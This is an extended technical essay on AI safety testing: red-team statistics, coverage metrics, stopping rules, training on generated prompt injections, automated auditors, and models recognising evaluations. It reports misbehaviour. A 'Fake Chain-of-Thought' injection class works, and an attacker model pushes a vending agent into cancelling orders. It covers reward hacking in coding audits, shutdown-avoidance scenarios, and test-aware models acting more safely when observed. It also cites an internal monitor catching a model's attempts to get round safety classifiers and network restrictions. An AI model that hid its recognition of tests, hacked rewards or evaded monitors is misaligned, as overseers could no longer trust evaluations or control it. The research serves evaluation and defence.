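In an adaptive attack, an expert might make 100 attempts, each based on the last, and Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a model is acceptable depends on how often the same procedure would break an unsafe model and an acceptable one. As an illustration, suppose it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If the procedure instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is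 only 1.5, and five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one from the first procedure. To measure how often an attack breaks unsafe models, a developer has to run it on a model known to be unsafe, and according to Kaur almost no laboratory publishes the result.

Published reports often leave out even simpler facts. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the report did not state how many of the 1,640 sampled responses were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such reports, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials.

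Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from logged chatbot conversations. On a scale based on shared wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same result. This confirms that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, as expected for collections of harmful requests. The comparison does not show how closely they resemble real attacks, because the logs were mostly ordinary conversations. Kaur calls the two benchmarks partly redundant, but on another measure they were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

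### Coverage scores

Because failures can be rare, testers also measure how much the tests cover, whether or not any test finds a failure. The simplest measure is a count of the categories tested, such as the filled cells in a grid of harms and attack styles. Adding tests never lowers the count, and it has a clear maximum. But a full grid covers only the categories somebody listed, and a cell counts as filled whether it has one weak test or 500 good ones.

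The spread of the tests' embeddings, which Tava's retention measure tracks, can be measured without a list. It can show that a generator is repeating itself, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop, because adding useful tests in the middle of the range lowers the average distance between tests, and no particular value means that the tests are complete.

Neuron coverage instead measures activity inside the target. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it for neural networks by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's units, or neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The result depends heavily on that threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), coverage is 67%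 at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. A small number of inputs can also produce a high score. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage makes a better test suite. They altered two standard attack methods to also raise coverage, then generated 2,095 suites for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. Of 64 comparisons, only two showed a strong positive link between coverage and the share of successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. In 44, higher coverage went with less natural images. These are correlations, and the researchers do not call the measure useless, but the results are a good reason not to make coverage the generator's goal.

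*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures earlier studies credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the tests.

Results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several coverage measures to models including BERT and Llama 2 in *Antidote or Placebo?*. They added two kinds of edited text to an ordinary test set, some that made the model fail and similar ones that left its answer unchanged. The texts that caused failures raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones, so most of the gain came from the text being new. Coverage did correlate with the variety of the tests in most configurations, but a tester can measure variety more easily from the texts themselves.

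*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) is more favourable to coverage criteria. It reports marked differences in neuron coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. These differences may help developers detect jailbreaks, but high coverage doesn't show that a test suite has found most of the ways to jailbreak the model.

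Newer measures try to capture how neurons vary together, but some lose properties needed for deciding when to stop testing. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examine a leading variance-based measure in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two tests push a neuron's output to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell when the score is high enough.

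### A stopping rule

Coverage scores work best for choosing the next tests. Testers can base the decision to stop on failure classes, with a limit set before the run. Kaur ties that limit to how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean result has to shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

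For the email assistant, a workable rule has four steps.

1. Run the search until the curve of failure classes flattens, and repair what it found.
2. Freeze the generator and draw 3,000 fresh, independent emails from it. If any shows a class missing from the log, add the class, repair the cause and repeat this step.
3. Run a second generator that uses a different model and different kinds of input. If it finds new classes, the first generator was exhausted and the search should continue with the second.
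4. Stop when neither generator finds a new class, and publish the limit together with a list of what the tests left out.

The published statement might read as follows. The frozen generator's 3,000 fresh emails revealed no new class of failure, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 1,000 of its emails would reveal one. The tests used single emails and short threads in English and Turkish. They did not cover the other languages that make up 5% of traffic, calendar invitations, attackers who adapt to the assistant's replies, or failures that the scorer cannot recognise, such as a promise the user would never make. The limit applies only to the generator's emails and does not estimate how often users will meet a failure.

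## When the tested model has learned the tests

If the developers trained the email assistant on 50,000 emails from a frozen generator, a run without failures on 3,000 fresh emails from the same generator means much less. The assistant may have improved only on that generator's output.

A target can also do well because it recognises generated tests and behaves differently in them. Generated scenarios tend to share features, such as a mailbox that holds one suspicious message and almost nothing else. A model may be more cautious when those features are present than it is with ordinary users. Both problems can arise without any intent to deceive. Developers look for failures so that they can train the model out of them, and a model can learn to associate certain features with caution.

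### An attacker that also supplies the training

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker, by self-play against a varied group of language models that learned to defend at the same time. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The defenders earned one for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned the full reward by refusing everything.

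Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red the same way for each production model since GPT-5.3.

The 0.05% failure rate given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, was measured on direct prompt injections in environments held out from training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect injection as one that arrives in material a tool passes to the model. An injection in a stranger's email would reach the email assistant indirectly.

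The 0.05% figure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist the kinds of direct injection that GPT-Red writes, even in unfamiliar settings. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and it also worked outside its training scenarios. After practising in a simulation, it made a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 Sol had kept its general abilities and did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

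The figure cannot show whether the weaknesses are gone or GPT-Red has stopped writing the attacks that would expose them. In the earlier example of a narrowed attacker, family A made up 99.75% of the emails and family B 0.25%, and B succeeded 60% of the time. If the developers train the assistant to resist A completely and leave B untouched, the narrowed attacker's success rate falls from about 90% to 0.15%, but someone who uses family B will still succeed 60% of the time.

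GPT-Red is probably more varied than that attacker, because self-play kept removing the reward for familiar attacks. It also revises its attempts based on the target's responses. But OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so it could not learn during training what works against the finished model.

Other results allow for higher failure rates. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol only as below 10%. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still succeed, which could mean many successes for an attacker who can make hundreds of attempts.

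### How GPT-5.6 fared against other people's attacks

A competitor, Anthropic, ran the most informative outside test. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, it tested several developers' models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan, a security company, built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government testing institutes after a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Participants searched for attacks in 28 new scenarios, and the builders kept 1,130 that worked well across different models.

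| Model | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI had trained it on attacks from GPT-Red. The 0.05% figure covers direct injections, so the two results are compatible, but this one suggests that the improvement did not carry over to these attacks. A single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, rather than the observed 20%, so some scenarios were much more vulnerable than others, as in CAISI's tests.

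Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. It tested Claude without additional safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may have safeguards of their own. The attacks were a fixed collection, chosen because they worked on several models, so the rates do not show how the models would fare against a typical attack, or how Sol would fare against an attacker who adapts to it. But Anthropic's interest does not easily explain the near-tie between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because a bias against OpenAI's models would probably affect both.

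Anthropic's adaptive tests have a similar limit to OpenAI's. Anthropic used Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and ran it on the same scenarios against Claude Opus 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts (about 45 of 8,000) when the model reasoned before answering, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. The success rate therefore fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half. An attacker retrained against Opus 5 might do better than one that had practised only on its predecessors.

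### When training on generated attacks does generalise

Training on generated attacks can also protect a model against human attackers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to instructions from the system, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally any tool.

Each training task had a high-priority instruction (such as never revealing a PIN), a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program to score the reply. An attacker model filled the gap. It tried a message on the current version of the target, received the score, and revised the message until it chose to stop or ran out of attempts. The attacker could change only the lower-priority message, not the rule that defined a failure. The researchers also excluded tasks that needed a judge model, since the attacker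 or the target might have learned to exploit the judge.

Some tasks disguised harmless requests as forbidden ones and counted a refusal as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A developer who looked only at attack results would have chosen the less helpful model.

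The full training produced these changes.

| Test | Resisted before training | Resisted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's static set of prompt injections | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and user instructions | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer instructions | 86% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues then asked 127 paid workers to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. For each combination of model and task type, the researchers put $30 per assigned worker into a shared bounty, usually $510 in total, and divided it among those who succeeded, so a worker earned more when fewer others succeeded.

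| Target | Share of tasks in which the attack succeeded | Average attempts per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 |

The output monitor was a second copy of the trained model that checked each reply, and an attack failed if the monitor caught the violation. The drop from 36.2% to 11.7% is far larger than chance would explain. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 18 to 31 percentage points. The monitor's extra benefit is less certain, because its interval runs from just below zero to about nine or ten points.

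This is the best evidence here that generated attacks can teach something general. The workers' tasks came from the same 19 types as the training tasks, so their results show that the training carried over to new attackers, but not whether it carried over to new kinds of task. The gains on benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks are some evidence that it did, although the result for conflicts between system and developer instructions did not change.

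After training, the model scored 100% on the static set, but the workers still succeeded in about 31 of 265 tasks, a score of 88%. The two scores are compatible because the tests measure different things, but a developer with only the static set would have found nothing left to repair. Fixed tests also understated the monitor's value. On those tests, extra safeguards made the trained model only slightly more robust and reduced its capability. However, the monitor considerably slowed an attacker that could learn.

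Guo and colleagues tested their trained target against an attacker that learns, a check that GPT-Red's 0.05% result lacks. They froze the target and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, a version of GPT-5 without its safety training. The attacker's success rate started low and rose as it trained. The target had become harder to attack, but the initial rate was low partly because the attacker had not yet learned to attack this target.

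### How automated auditors write scenarios

It matters most that a model can recognize a test when the test checks whether it will misbehave given the opportunity. Developers often generate these tests with an automated auditor, a language model that invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's actions.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an update to one such tool, first released in October 2025. A person writes a seed instruction, for example to find out whether an email assistant will hide a mistake from its user. The auditor invents the user, the company, the emails and the mistake, then talks to the assistant. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for many kinds of behaviour, so Petri is suitable for exploring what a model might do.

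Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced, instead measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. It has four stages.

1. Understanding: a model reads a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out what the test should measure.
2. Ideation: a model writes detailed scenarios, including the user, the target's instructions and the tools available.
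3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating the tools.
4. Judgment: a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom usually reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7. On 40 hand-labelled transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' scores. A suite can have far fewer distinct scenarios than tests. With the diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each.

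The auditor's ability also affects the result, as the choice of attacker did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, then had different auditors act out the same scenarios with it and with an unaltered model. The two models' average scores differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but by only one point when GPT-5 was.

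### Making invented scenarios more realistic

An auditor that invents everything in a test leaves clues that the target is being tested. Users may make implausible requests, two tools may return inconsistent results, or the opportunity to misbehave may be too obvious. Anthropic calls these environment-driven cues and distinguishes them from task-driven cues, which come from the situation itself. For example, a test of whether the email assistant would conceal evidence of fraud must contain evidence of fraud, and that alone may make the target suspicious.

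For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite if the action looks unrealistic. The company also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misbehaviour appear later and less conspicuously. Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned that they might be in a test, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. The drop was 37.2% with the classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

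Anthropic revised the seeds in response to suspicion that models voiced, so the revisions may have left in clues that models notice but don't mention. The company expects some effect on silent recognition but has no firm evidence of its size. The revisions also led some targets to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities that were now better hidden. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a more realistic test can therefore mean that the test has become weaker.

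In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) let Petri's auditor draw on real system instructions, tool definitions and code instead of inventing everything. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program whose tests it could not pass honestly, and told it not to alter those tests, to see how often it would cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking.

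To measure realism, researchers showed a judge model an audit transcript beside a transcript of real use and asked it to identify the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs the judge got wrong, so 50% would mean it was guessing. Real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking.

This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits, but the evidence is limited. With 50 audits in each condition, if Sonnet 4.5 cheated about half the time, the experiment could only have detected a difference of around 20 percentage points or more. The audits also still looked more like tests than real use does. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, more realistic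 audits produced slightly more cheating, but with wide margins of error.

Real material helped less when the situation itself was unusual. In a scenario where the target learned that it would be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate against a mixed set of real conversations stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding real material then increased it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake harmful requests from real users for tests when it compared them with routine coding sessions.

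### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed, and much of it comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity or its written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews these studies. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing remarks about being in a test. Abdelnabi and Salem also changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In 2026, Aranguri and Bloom found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

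Aranguri and Bloom's result is a correlation, and a scenario that looks dangerous could cause both the model's remark about being tested and its safer behaviour. Knecht and colleagues' experiment avoids that problem by editing the model's written reasoning, but the model may still recognise the test without writing that down. Recognising a test can clearly change behaviour in some models, but nobody can yet assume an effect of a particular size in a new one.

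How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor measure of how often it recognises a test. In UK AI Security Institute results cited by Donnelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests when asked after the interaction, and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic found that the later Opus 5 also mentions being tested less than the models it was compared with, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Given the earlier results, this doesn't show that Opus 5 recognises fewer tests.

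A tester can estimate how much recognition might be hiding. Let a be the share of tests that the target recognises, r its failure rate on those tests and u its failure rate on the others. The measured failure rate is then

m = ar + (1 − a)u.

In the extreme case where the target never fails a test it recognises, r is zero and u = m/(1 − a). With a at 45.5%, a measured failure rate of 1% would correspond to about 1.8% on unrecognised tests. If the target recognised 95% of the tests, the same 1% would correspond to 20%. This assumes that recognised and unrecognised scenarios are otherwise equally likely to cause a failure. They may not be, since the most tempting scenarios are often the least plausible.

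The hard part is measuring a. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, while keeping that judgment out of its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods that read a model's internal activity, including ten linear probes, but none could reliably predict the sign.

Under the standard instructions, the model marked as tests 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. This was lower than the 14.8% it marked in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. When it was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, it marked 94.3% of the HarmBench requests. The experiment covered one specially trained model, so it is weak evidence about how other models recognise tests, but it shows that current methods can fail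 to detect this recognition even when it depends on simple clues.

Until better methods exist, a tester can run each scenario with and without a sentence telling the target that it is in a test, then compare the target's behaviour. If an email assistant leaks a document in 8% of runs without the sentence and 1% of runs with it, its behaviour depends strongly on being told that it is in a test. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the target may have recognised both versions as tests or ignored the sentence.

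### Checks on both problems

A second generator that the developers have never used in training is the most direct check on whether the training carried over. As in the stopping rule, it should use a different model and different kinds of input, and preferably come from different people. It should also be able to learn from the current target, as Guo and colleagues' attacker did. Suppose the email assistant fails on 0.05% of emails from its training generator and 6% from the second. The developers can repair the new failures, but once they train on them, the second generator is no longer an independent check.

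A tester can check whether a model has learned particular test cases, including any that leaked into its training data, by writing new cases with the same method and running the model on both the old and new sets. Because the new set might be harder, she also runs both sets on an earlier version of the model that was trained on neither.

| Version of the assistant | Failure rate on old tests | Failure rate on fresh tests |
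| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 20% | 22% |
| Current version | 2% | 12% |

In this invented example, the earlier version fails the fresh tests two percentage points more often than the old ones, and the current version fails them ten points more often. About eight points of the current version's gap probably come from familiarity with the old tests. With 1,000 independent tests in each set, the 95% interval for that estimate is roughly four to 12 points. The current version is still better than the earlier one. Its failure rate on fresh tests is 12%, down from 22%, though this is a smaller improvement than its 2% failure rate on the old tests would suggest. The comparison requires an earlier version that had no exposure to the old tests, so for attacks like GPT-Red's, OpenAI would have to use a model from before GPT-5.3.

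Tests built from logged use are harder for a model to recognize, because most of what it sees is genuine. The tester copies a real session up to the point where something could go wrong, and lets the new model continue from there. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 included 163 scenarios that began with real sessions offering good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. Other scenarios continued real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless. The new model may still recognize the test later if the simulated replies look different from the genuine ones. The earlier turns also may not resemble what the new model would have written.

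A developer can also examine real sessions without turning them into tests. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Because the sessions were real, the model had no invented scenario to recognise. However, the figure includes only what the monitor caught, and it covers use by Anthropic's staff, not the public.

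Privacy limits both uses of logs. The email assistant's logs contain letters from landlords, doctors and relatives who never chose to use it, so the user's permission alone does not settle whether testers may read them. Replacing names and account numbers helps, but a distinctive family dispute can still identify people. Heavy editing also makes the text look artificial, which is the problem that using real logs was meant to avoid.

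Researchers often use the logs that are easiest to get. Kissane and colleagues' main comparison used 25 of the first author's own coding sessions, and their second set had 30 transcripts, 20 from WildChat. Donnelly and colleagues note that WildChat may contain an unusual amount of toxic material because its users were anonymous. For the email assistant, a developer might have to rely on employees who volunteer their mailboxes. These mailboxes would provide realistic tests of meeting requests and invoices, but few emails from a frightened tenant or a user who writes in Hindi.

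## Setting independent tests aside

Fresh tests, a second generator and real mailboxes all cost more per test than rerunning a developer's existing generator. Whether they are worth the money depends more on which failures the methods miss in common than on how many each finds on its own.

### Why shared misses matter

Suppose the email assistant has 100 faults, 80 of them easy to find and 20 hard. The generator finds 95% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, so it misses 4 easy and 18 hard faults, or 22% of the total. A second generator with the same detection rates, working independently, finds nearly all the remaining easy faults but only a tenth of the remaining hard ones, so the two together miss 16.4%.

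The developer could instead hire people who find 50% of the easy faults and 60% of the hard ones. Working alone, they would miss 48% of all faults, more than twice as many as the generator. But they would find most of the hard faults, which the generator is bad at finding, so the two together would miss only 9.2%.

Let a(i) be the probability that method A misses fault i, and b(i) the probability that method B misses it. If the methods work separately on each fault, the share of faults that both miss is

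mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to miss the same faults and negative when each tends to find faults the other misses.

| Added to the generator | Misses alone | Both would miss if misses were unrelated | Covariance (percentage points) | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A second generator with the same profile | 22% | 4.8% | +11.6 | 16.4% |
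| People | 48% | 10.6% | −1.4 | 9.2% |

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, derived this formula for software testing. They proved that repeating one method always misses more faults than multiplying its miss rates would predict, unless every fault is equally hard for it to find. They also proved that when a tester has no reason to prefer one method over another, mixing methods works better than repeating one for the same effort, and the best mixture spreads the effort as evenly as possible.

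Their data came from students who looked for 16 planted faults in two railway signalling programs. The 27 who read the code missed 42.6% of the faults on average, and the 36 who ran tests missed 48.3%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code readers would miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair would miss the fewest because readers and testers tended to miss different faults. On faults involving a train's route across track sections, readers missed 70% and testers 29%, while on the other faults readers missed 33% and testers 55%. No mixed pair worked on a program, and 16 faults is a small sample. Still, the mixed pair had the lowest calculated miss rate in each program, including one where the covariance was slightly positive.

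The case for adding people is weaker if the hard faults rarely matter. If each hard fault does a tenth as much harm as an easy one because fewer users meet it, the generator and the people leave 3.3% of the harm, while two generators leave 2.2%. In this example, people are the better addition only if a hard fault matters at least a fifth as much as an easy one. For the email assistant, a hard fault that sends a contract to a stranger would matter that much, but an odd line break in a Hindi reply probably wouldn't.

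### People and models make the same mistakes

Separate teams can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. The programs were reliable, and six never failed in a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the failures had been unrelated, that number would have been about 126, calculated from the paper's test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Four of the students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers.

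Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program. Supporters of running several versions in parallel criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from coding agents built on models from several companies, and found the same pattern. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

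Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The same risk applies to tests, because generators that all work from one written rule about what the email assistant may do will share that rule's gaps.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among five programs across 224 problems and 12 models. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. A different model is therefore a better second generator than another copy of the same one, but it is only partly independent.

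Better models may be even less independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a scorer also overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

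Majority-vote results can greatly understate how well a pool of test generators would do, because only one generator needs to find a real fault, provided the scorer can confirm it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Pooling is also limited by the cases on which every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. The observed figure rests on 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, but it shows why measuring generators two at a time can make a large collection look safer than it is.

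Models answered questions or wrote programs in all these experiments, and none of the experiments counted the faults that several test generators all missed in the same target. The wider claim that models from one source fail together when they build, defend and attack software is still a hypothesis, according to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026). Ghanem proposes measuring this for any pair of builder and tester by dividing the tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

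Suppose the same model family wrote the email assistant's code and generates its tests. The tests miss 20 of 50 known flaws in that code, but only 11 of 50 flaws that outsiders planted. The miss rate is 1.8 times as high for the family's own flaws, which suggests that it tends to overlook the kinds of flaws it introduces, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 1.0 to 3.4. A developer would need a few hundred flaws to be sure.

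### Benchmarks that favour the model that wrote them

Shared habits can also raise a model's score on tests it wrote itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models each write 200 texts per language, collect translations from all three, and grade them. The table gives each model's average rank (lower is better) when translating four less common languages into English.

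| Model that wrote and graded the tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. To find out whether this came from the texts or the grading, Xu and colleagues also had an unrelated program grade the translations. GPT-4.1 kept most of its advantage, so the texts were the main cause. Claude lost most of its advantage, which had therefore come mainly from the grading.

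Each model had an advantage in translating the texts it had written because it kept reusing its own patterns, even though its instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. In two of the languages, more than a fifth of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. Choosing more varied texts only partly reduced the bias.

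The researchers chose these languages because all three models score almost perfectly on common languages, which makes any bias hard to measure. They had no absolute measure of quality in this comparison, so they treated the other models' rankings as the standard. The effect may not be universal. *Silencer* (2025) also measured self-favouring in generated benchmarks, but found that some models tend to score lower than expected on tests that models write.

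If the email assistant runs on the same model that writes its Hindi tests, a high score in Hindi is weak evidence. The developer should have a different model or a Hindi speaker write some of the tests, and use a scorer that is neither the assistant's model nor the test writer. Xu and colleagues consider a model-written benchmark reliable when a strong model tests much weaker ones, because the difference in quality between the models is then larger than the bias.

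### Dividing a budget

Suppose the developer has $200,000 to test one release of the email assistant. The prices below are invented, but the reasoning works with others.

| Part | Starting budget | What it buys | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated tests | $100,000 | Computing, engineers' time and hand checks of the scorer | None |
| Reserved tests | $30,000 | 1,000 new cases at $30 each, written outside the generator's team | $30,000 |
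| Human red team | $40,000 | 400 hours at $100 | $15,000 |
| External testing | $30,000 | 300 hours at $100 | $15,000 |

Half of the starting budget goes to tests that the generator does not write. This follows Littlewood and colleagues, who recommend an even split when nobody knows which method is better.

Each part's minimum depends on what it has to detect. A tester needs about 300 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1%. If a person needs half an hour to write and run a case, 300 cases take 150 hours and cost $15,000. The red team and the external testers each need that much, because either may share blind spots with the developer's engineers or with the other. Adding the reserved tests brings the minimum to $60,000, or 30% of the budget. A developer with half the money would still need $60,000, because the number of tests needed to detect rare failures doesn't depend on the budget.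 If it can't afford that, it should make a weaker claim about the release.

The developer can move the other $140,000 between methods. After each round of testing, the developer counts the failure classes each method found that were new to the shared log, and divides by the amount spent on that method. Suppose $25,000 of generated tests found two new classes in the latest round, while $10,000 of red-team time found three. That is 0.8 classes per $10,000 for the generator and 3 for the red team, so the developer should move some money to the red team.

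The developer should move money between the methods slowly, because even if both had the same yield, the human testers would find at least three of the five failure classes about 14% of the time. Moving about $10,000 per round limits the damage from a lucky result. The developer should also weight the classes by harm. Otherwise, money will move from a method that finds a leaked contract to one that finds many odd line breaks.

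This rule does not apply to the reserved tests. They are meant to measure the assistant rather than find new kinds of failure, so judging them by how many they find would soon leave them without resources.

The strongest argument for spending everything on automation is that repetition is cheap. In the example with 100 faults, eight runs of the same generator would miss 8.6% of them, slightly fewer than one run plus the people. If seven extra runs cost less than the people, the developer should buy the runs. Ghanem cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, where automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 previously unknown ones in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. He adds that people share biases of their own, and that independence can instead come from a different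 model, an ordinary code-checking program or a mathematical proof, for the faults each covers.

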